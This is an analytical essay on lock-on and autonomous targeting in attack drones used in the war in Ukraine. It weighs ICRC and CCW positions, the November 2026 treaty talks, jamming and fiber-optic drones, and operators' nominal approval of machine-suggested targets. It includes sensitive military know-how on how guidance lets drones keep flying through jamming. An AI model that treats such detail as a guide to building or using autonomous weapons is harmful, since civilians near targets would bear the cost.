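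The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the rules on precaution may require an attacker to use another feasible weapon if it would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike. The paper covers weapons that select their own targets and expressly excludes systems whose only autonomy lies in navigation or in "locking on" to targets defined in advance. But the treaty duty to choose a less harmful weapon applies to every attack. A crew with a fiber-optic drone ready to fly should therefore prefer it to one with lock-on when civilians are near the target and the two would work about equally well.

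"Feasible" includes military as well as humanitarian considerations. A commander with two spools of cable left might reasonably save them for targets in towns, where the ability to call off a strike matters most. He would have a weaker case if he had never considered which targets most needed that ability.

An early decision to strike becomes less reliable the longer a weapon flies without contact. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. Such a change is very unlikely in 12 seconds, but a car could easily change drivers in the 20 minutes that the D4 attack drone spent off course during its trial. The ICRC insists that attackers must keep their information up to date until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, so instructions given beforehand are not enough.

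### When the software chooses

The ICRC holds that only people can determine whether an attack by a weapon that selects its own targets is lawful. Since no one intervenes after activation, the user must be satisfied when activating the weapon that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. That is realistic only under strict limits. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, keeps the others away from civilians, and restricts how long and how widely those weapons operate.

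Sari objects that this puts the judgment at the wrong time. Deciding that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't settle whether the thing a sensor has just detected is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van". Someone or something has to check the particular object, and with an autonomous weapon that can happen only after activation. If humans had to make every legal determination beforehand, he argues, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC doesn't accept. In his view, an army may delegate parts of the task to a machine if an operator can predict how it will perform and account for it afterward, but humans still bear the legal obligations.

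Sari is right that the last check comes after activation. His argument offers little support for the drones now in use, though, because it depends on software that can make that check. Kateryna Bondar said telling soldiers from civilians was an unsolved problem. Sari's alternatives are to have the weapon hand control back to a person, which a jammed drone can't do, or break off whenever an attack would require a judgment beyond its abilities. A drone that breaks off whenever civilians or civilian property might be at risk would abandon many attacks near towns.

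The two positions differ more over vehicles. The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. An ordinary truck or fuel tanker becomes a lawful target only through its use or purpose, which its shape doesn't reveal. The limit would bar a Hornet from choosing many of its usual targets itself, but an operator who knew what a truck was carrying could still approve the strike. The ICRC also says that activating a weapon against military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. This is a serious objection to letting software choose targets on supply roads that civilians also use.

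A person can also approve a target without really checking it. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warn, in work summarized by Molfar, that operators may trust a machine's recommendation more than their own judgment, especially when recommendations come quickly. In the extreme case, the operator only presses the button. A Hornet operator who accepts every red square within a second follows the rule that a human approves each target but verifies almost nothing.

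### Is a drone that keeps going safer than one that falls?

Supporters of onboard guidance can argue that it protects civilians. A jammed FPV drone drops its explosive wherever the link fails, while a drone with lock-on continues to an object that a person judged to be military. Kramer reports a broader argument from some experts, who would one day require AI in weapons because a bomb or shell falls without detecting what it will hit.

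The hit rates give the argument some support. At a 15% hit rate, an average of 5.7 drones fall, crash or miss for every one that hits. At 30%, the illustrative rate for launches with lock-on, the average is 2.3. If these rates are roughly right, lock-on more than halves the number of stray warheads per hit.

Where jammed drones fall matters as much as how many fall. Local jammers cut the link close to the target, so drones aimed at a truck on a field road fall in fields, where the main danger is unexploded warheads, while drones aimed at a truck parked in a village fall among houses. There, one accurate strike could well do less harm than six drones falling nearby, provided that nobody has walked up to the truck and the tracker stays on it. Lock-on is almost certainly safer for people who live near the flight path but away from the truck. It is more dangerous for anyone beside the truck,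 because the drone is much more likely to reach it.

Wide-area jamming weakens the argument because the pilot often has no chance to lock on. A drone in cruise control would fly on with its warhead over people who would have been safe if it had fallen.

The argument also assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. But according to NORDA, lock-on makes more targets worth striking, and Ukraine reported a steep rise in successful AI-guided strikes in 2026. Even if fewer warheads go astray per hit, more civilians can die if there are many more strikes or if strikes move into towns. The comparison also leaves out drones that stay connected, whose pilots can both keep them on target and steer them away.

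No public data can settle the question. That would take civilian casualty figures by type of guidance, along with the number of flights, and the UN mission doesn't publish its figures that way. On the available evidence, the case for lock-on is good for an isolated military vehicle behind a local jammer and poor for a target in a busy street. It doesn't apply to a drone that selects its own target, because the main advantage of lock-on is that a person has already judged the object.

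### Would the UN definition cover lock-on?

Since the 2010s, states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. On September 4, 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), such a system is a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, choose and attack a target with deadly results without its human operator taking part.

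According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that, under this wording, a system isn't excluded merely because people set the category of targets from which it chooses. The chair distinguished such a category from a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. On this reading, ordinary lock-on falls outside the description because the pilot has determined the specific target. It also falls outside the US and ICRC definitions.

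The chair also stressed that a system's capabilities matter, not its purpose or main function. This is relevant to the drones in Ukraine because several can reportedly work in more than one way. The table applies his explanation to them. Its answers are inferences, since the expert group hasn't ruled on any particular drone.

| Drone | Who determines the object | Does the UN description cover it? |
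|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with cruise control only | The pilot, after the link returns | No |
| FPV drone with simple lock-on | The pilot | No |
| Lock-on with software that can find a lost vehicle again | The pilot, unless the software switches vehicles | Probably not, but a state could argue that it is capable of selecting another |
| D4 sent to find a photographed car | People, before takeoff | Probably not |
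| Hornet whose operator approves a highlighted truck | The operator | Probably, if the same drone can also attack without approval |
| Molniya sent to find a tank at a chosen gas station | The software, according to Ukrainian experts | Probably, though Russia could call the station's tanks a specific group |

The Hornet would thus still fit the description even if the Azov unit leaves the decision to the operator, though whether a strike was lawful might depend on that policy. The United States (2020) raised this distinction in an earlier statement to the talks, asking whether the concern was the type of weapon or how people used it. Its example was a missile that can select and engage enemy tanks.

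Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider the description far too broad, because a system designed only to destroy equipment can also cause deaths, for instance through falling debris. Sari points out that "operating together" could include loose networks of sensors and weapons, where the components that choose a target may change from one strike to the next. Neither criticism would make the description cover simple lock-on. A drone can therefore fly for 12 seconds, or much longer in the D4's case, with nobody able to stop it and still not count as autonomous.

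States also disagree about how much the text commits them to. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and doesn't require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written shortly before the final session, welcomed the draft as a basis for a treaty. It also asked states to add a ban on targeting people and to restore earlier drafts' limit to objects that are military by nature.

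### The November decision

States met in Geneva from November 16, 2026 to decide whether to turn the text into a treaty. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted it within a year, according to a *Guardian* report cited in *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

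Løvold, who favors a treaty, says the draft became weaker overnight. At about two in the morning on November 21, it still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text.

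The states agreed to develop an instrument by consensus over the next two years but did not settle whether it will be binding. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the process should determine which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

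An instrument is therefore unlikely before late 2028, and Russia can block it. If it keeps the September description, its rules on human control will apply to drones that choose their own targets but not to most lock-on strikes. Those strikes will remain subject to Additional Protocol I, as artillery is, and to any rules the two armies set for their pilots.

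## Did jamming wear down cautious defaults?

With no treaty likely before late 2028, the two armies and their suppliers decide for themselves what an attack drone does without its pilot. The most common explanation for their choices is jamming, which would have worked through a chain of causes:

1. Jammers cut the link before many drones reached their targets.
2. A drone that hovered, landed, turned back or fell at that moment failed its mission.
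3. Those failures cost the armies drones, crews' time and sometimes lives.
4. Drone makers therefore let the drone carry on.

The evidence for steps 1 and 2 is strong, since a drone that falls when it loses the signal can't reach a truck protected by a jammer. Vyriy's statement that soldiers asked for cruise control and the Institute for the Study of War's account of why Ukraine pursued machine vision both support step 4. The meaning of "fail-safe" has also shifted. CSIS uses the term for the VGI-9's cruise control because it keeps a jammed drone from crashing, while in the hobby manuals the failsafe usually makes an FPV drone fall.

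Step 3 is weaker because an army can also respond to jamming by launching more drones instead of changing the software. A plain FPV drone costs only a few hundred dollars. Ukraine probably did a lot of this, since its FPV deliveries grew almost two and a half times in 2025. But more launches don't help against a jammer that covers the crew's frequency, so the pressure to change the software was greatest for well-protected targets.

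### Predictions from before the war

Four years before the invasion, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped create the Pentagon's guidelines on autonomous weapons, asked what a combat aircraft should do once the enemy has jammed its communications. In the talk, transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), he said it could come home, keep taking pictures, attack targets that people had already planned, or attack new ones it found. He said militaries would have to write some answer into the code.

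Drones in the war have since handled signal loss in several ways. A Mavic can return home. In Ukraine's Spider's Web raid, drones that lost their signal continued along a programmed route and struck their assigned targets, according to 24 Канал. It remains unclear whether any Ukrainian drone may attack a new target after losing its link.

Atherton's prewar article *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare* quotes Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, who also expected congestion and enemy interference to make remote piloting difficult. The Pentagon's CODE research program told developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second between a group of drones and their commander, about the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. Scharre estimated that this would carry a low-resolution snapshot every other second, enough to supervise a drone but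 not to steer one. Atherton concluded that poor links encourage autonomy and turn pilots into supervisors.

The forecasters were right that jamming would put pressure on cautious defaults, but they were mostly thinking of expensive aircraft that could return home. The drones that changed most in Ukraine cost a few hundred dollars and were not meant to return.

Scharre also explained why weapons that search for their own targets had stayed rare. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly a search pattern for Soviet ships, but retired it in the 1990s. Navy people asked him why anyone would launch an expensive, single-use missile without knowing where the ships were. He expected recoverable drones to remove that objection. In Ukraine a low price can remove it instead, because a crew can afford to send a $500 drone over a road that may be empty.

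However, a correct forecast doesn't prove that jamming was the cause, because someone who expected a pilot shortage to drive autonomy would have predicted much the same drones.

### What there was to wear down

Returning home when the signal fails is a cautious default on a Mavic, and there is no sign that crews have given it up, since they still want their camera drones back. One-way FPV drones had no such setting. Most fell when the signal failed because their software came from drone racing. No published account shows that either army chose this behavior to protect civilians, so lock-on replaced an inherited setting, probably not a rule the armies had believed in. Orders or software settings from 2022 and 2023 could show otherwise.

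Lock-on took away the pilot's ability to call off a strike in the last seconds. That ability was fairly new. Artillery crews have never been able to recall a shell, and Scharre dates homing weapons that can't be recalled to the Second World War, when Germany had a torpedo that steered toward the sound of ships' propellers.

Whether human control shrank depends on which weapon the lock-on drone replaced. If a crew would otherwise have flown an FPV drone by hand, control shrank by the roughly 10 seconds that the drone flies without a link. If the crew would otherwise have asked for artillery, control grew, because the pilot at least saw the target from a few hundred meters away. Watling reports that Ukrainian commanders turn to unguided artillery when their own jamming is heaviest, so lock-on drones have probably replaced some shells. Fire records showing which targets units switched from artillery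 to lock-on drones would help estimate how many.

### Reasons to build lock-on without jamming

Camera-based object tracking, the main component of lock-on, predates the jamming problem in Ukraine. CSIS reports that Skydio, an American drone maker, developed object tracking in 2014 for consumer drones that followed athletes, and later adapted it for military use.

Automatic steering is useful against any moving target, whether or not anyone is jamming. If a drone flying at 90 km/h chases a truck driving at 50 km/h from 300 m behind, it closes the distance in 27 seconds. If they meet head-on, the pilot has less than 8 seconds, and small steering errors matter much more. If the truck is crossing from the side, the drone's course needs constant correction, which software can make many times a second.

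Video delay makes the problem worse. The makers of the VGI-9 say it can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. At that speed, the two- to three-second delay that CSIS's interviewees described would put a vehicle 44 to 67 m from where the pilot sees it. Delays that long are more typical of digital or relayed video than of the analog video that many FPV drones still use, so delay was a strong reason for some drones and a weak one for others.

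The radio horizon is probably the most serious alternative explanation, because a hill or a row of trees can cut the link in the last seconds of flight just as a local jammer does.

Ukraine is also short of soldiers. The Kyiv Independent puts Russia's manpower advantage at roughly three to one, and Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a front line increasingly held by machines. But replacing infantry doesn't require autonomy. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, and CSIS says people steered all the machines remotely. Autonomy helps when skilled pilots are scarce. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, which would appeal to an army short of pilots even without jamming.

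Russian forces also hunt the pilots. An article in International Policy Digest argues that reducing the connection between drone and operator is currently the most viable approach when operators are targets. Lock-on barely reduces it, since a pilot using a radio has to transmit during the whole approach and can stop only in the last seconds. Danger to crews explains lock-on less well than it explains satellite links, which let the pilot sit far away, or drones with no link at all.

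Marketing can't explain why six of seven Ukrainian makers passed a test against a moving vehicle, although makers did have a marketing reason to call simple functions AI.

Ukraine's interceptor drones, which it flies against Shaheds, are a useful comparison because their main problems are speed and staffing. A few crews have to cover a large country, and the Kyiv Independent quotes an argument that software would adjust to a maneuvering Shahed better than a pilot who depends on a delayed connection. Scharre makes a similar point about speed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, comparing war with stock trading, where people can't intervene within milliseconds. Yet in late 2025 Azhnyuk said that most Ukrainian interceptors still lacked AI, while the newspaper considered it fairly standard on FPV drones. This suggests that speed and staffing pressures weren't enough by themselves to bring early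 adoption of onboard guidance, and that jamming sped it up. The evidence is modest, since interceptors are a newer product and Azhnyuk sells guidance modules.

| Reason | Would it have produced lock-on without jamming? | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving targets | Yes | How often pilots lock on when their link is good |
| Radio horizon | Yes | Flight logs that separate links lost to terrain from links lost to jamming |
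| Video delay | On drones with slow video | Measured delays for each type of drone, with the share of strikes that used lock-on |
| Too few skilled pilots | Probably | Whether units with the most new pilots adopted it first |
| Attacks on pilots | No | Crew losses before and after units switched to lock-on |
| Marketing | No, only the claims | Test results with every launch counted |

Lock-on would therefore probably have reached the front without jamming, but later and on fewer drones. Cruise control is harder to explain without jamming. A pilot might use it to cross a radio dead zone behind a hill, but its makers describe it as a way to fly through jamming, and it doesn't help with moving targets or delayed video.

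### Fiber as a counterexample

The same jamming also led to the fiber-optic drone, which a pilot can steer until impact. Armies could therefore deal with lost links without giving up control. Other makers improved the radio. CSIS reports that Skydio's older X2 drone used fixed frequencies, performed badly under Russian jamming and hurt the company's reputation in Ukraine. Skydio visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what it learned to build the X10D, which resists jamming. The German company Quantum Systems gave its Vector reconnaissance drone a data link that switches frequency when the enemy jams one.

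Both armies were already pursuing machine vision by mid-2023, and the Institute for the Study of War says that they turned to fiber-optic drones when the software disappointed them. A timeline in Euromaidan Press, which puts jamming in 2023, Russian fiber-optic drones in 2024 and the race for autonomous drones in 2025, could give the impression that they turned to autonomy only after trying to keep the pilot connected. The cable kept the final seconds under human control, but there is no evidence that either army bought fiber for that reason, so neither can be expected to keep it if something cheaper works as well.

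Most of the evidence so far suggests that expensive fiber is not pushing designers back toward onboard guidance, contrary to Gardiner's prediction. By September 2026, after the price of cable had risen several times over, 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard were fiber-optic, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). That is far above the 12 to 16% implied by deliveries to the armed forces in 2025. The Russian state outlet Vesti cites a *Financial Times* forecast that drone makers' demand for fiber will reach 146 million km by the end of 2026, 155% more than a year earlier. That would put the 2025 total at about 57 million km, close to the doubtful figure of 60 million, so the forecast is better evidence that demand is rising than of the amount.

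The National Guard also includes the Azov corps, which flies Hornets. Fiber and onboard guidance therefore serve partly different purposes, even within one service. Cable suits short flights against jammed or hidden targets, and onboard guidance suits targets farther away than any spool can reach. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes the Vyriy 15, a Ukrainian FPV drone in the $500 class with AI terminal guidance. It reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 km away, too far for a fiber-optic cable.

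Price may still matter for ordinary FPV drones, where a cheap guidance module is a direct alternative to a fiber-optic spool. Old contracts may also have protected units from the new prices. Monthly purchase data by guidance type, with units that buy their own drones separated from those the state supplies, would show whether crews switch when they have to pay.

### From marking a target to choosing one

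Lock-on could lead to drones that select their own targets, either because the hardware and code carry over or because people get used to leaving the end of a strike to a machine. Molfar argues that once software finds and classifies targets and a person merely confirms them, full autonomy is only one step away, and that step doesn't require better hardware or software. But Molfar starts from target recognition, which is already a stage beyond simple lock-on.

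Makers' plans give some support to the idea that jamming wore down cautious defaults. The Ukrainian company ZIR, which sells a lock-on kit, told CSIS that it was working toward a system that could find and attack targets within a set zone without communication. The Fourth Law has automatic targeting on its road map. In October 2026, the company's communications director, Maksym Savanevskyi, gave an interview that LB.ua headlined with the claim that development can no longer be stopped, from which his company would profit if it were true.

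Jamming, however, is a much weaker reason to let software select targets than to use lock-on, which already solves the problem of a local jammer. Software has to find the target itself only if the pilot never gets to see it, for example because jamming covers the whole approach. Software-selected targeting is therefore more likely under wide-area jamming or at long distances.

The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, and so no link for a jammer to cut. Molfar attributes Russia's interest in such drones mainly to the problem of range, which the Starlink shutdown made worse. Jamming may still have played a part, because if a designer expects Ukrainian jammers to cut the link, an antenna only adds weight and a signal to detect.

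Weapons did not have to go through lock-on before they could find their own targets. The Israeli Harpy, which Scharre described in 2018, can search over hundreds of kilometers for up to two and a half hours and attack an enemy radar that it finds itself. Ukrainian investigators hold software from the Molniya and could compare it with software from captured Russian lock-on drones. Large amounts of shared code would be good evidence that one was developed from the other. If the Molniya's software came mainly from visual navigation, lock-on would look much less like a step toward drones that find their own targets.

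### Battlefield habits and the norm of human control

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that norms come from how armies repeatedly use their weapons as well as from what governments sign. If so, thousands of lock-on strikes could change what people accept as human control before governments agree to the change. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), draws on a 2023 study by Bode and Watts to add that control can become nominal when operators have only seconds to check a target the computer suggests. It also gives fear of jamming as one reason militaries want weapons that keep fighting when communications are cut.

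Molfar cites a study by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research that reached a similar conclusion. It found that effective control depends on much more than a button for canceling the attack, including the interface, the operator's training, the difficulty of the task and the time available. In a lock-on strike, the button stops working once the drone loses its link to the operator.

A good objection to applying Bode's argument to lock-on is that the accepted rule concerned who chooses the target, not whether anyone can stop the weapon. In 2018 Scharre called a weapon semi-autonomous if a person chose the target and the weapon then pursued it within tight limits. By that standard, adding lock-on to an FPV drone changed nothing. But pilots of small drones could once watch until impact, and now they often can't.

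Reports can also make operations sound more autonomous than they are. Grey and Segerie quote a Ukrainian commander saying that his side already conducts "fully robotic operations without human intervention". But the Lyptsi attack, which CSIS describes as the first fully unmanned operation, had remote operators throughout.

Bode's argument would gain support if the time between a person's choice and the strike kept growing while officials still called the strike a human decision. The D4 trial, with its 20 minutes off course, is an early case to follow. Training manuals and orders from several years would be better evidence than speeches, especially if earlier ones set a maximum lock distance near civilians and later ones relaxed it.

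In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will completely push aside human decisions about proportionality and civilian harm. She thinks a battlefield could plausibly have hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones within a few years. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country at war should balance survival against ethics, which shows that the Ukrainian side still expects to have to explain its choices.

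### Restraints that have held

The Kyiv Independent reports that there is "no chance" Ukraine will let its deep-strike drones choose their own targets any time soon, because they spend so long flying over Russian cities and civilians. This is a reporter's judgment from late 2025, and the article cites no order. The restraint also limits Ukraine fairly little, since refineries and factories don't move and planners can choose them before takeoff. It would be harder to maintain for aircraft and air defense systems, both of which Fedorov named as targets for the carrier drone that he said could find and strike them by itself.

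A second case involves drones that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who supplied the technology, says attacked Russian soldiers without human involvement in 2024. Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, an article on the Swiss site watson.ch, reports that they also destroyed a truck. Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that this was a test and that the technology had never been put into practice, according to *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), from the Lithuanian outlet Lrytas. If he is right, Ukraine had a weapon that killed without a human decision and held it back for two years. But he was speaking at a press event organized by a Ukrainian embassy, where he had reason to reassure people, and the drones may not have worked well enough to use. Test records with the number of launches and misses would help show whether Ukraine held the drones back out of caution or because they performed poorly.

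People also still make key decisions in air defense, despite the pressure for speed. Ukraine's defense ministry said its technology could automate up to 95% of the process of intercepting an enemy drone, with the operator only designating the target, according to 24 Канал. The Latvian interceptor Blaze leaves the decision to fire to a person. An army has a selfish reason to keep this rule, since the sky over Ukraine is full of its own drones, which an interceptor could hit by mistake. The rule may therefore last longer than one that protects only other people.

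The Azov unit's policy of leaving every decision to the operator is the most informative example of restraint, because the same officer said the software could attack without an operator. He said he did not want to depend too much on AI, so the policy may last only as long as crews distrust the software. A better test would be whether the policy continues as target recognition improves and operators become scarce. The drones' stored logs could show how long operators take to approve a target, how often they refuse, and whether any drone has attacked an unapproved target after losing its link.
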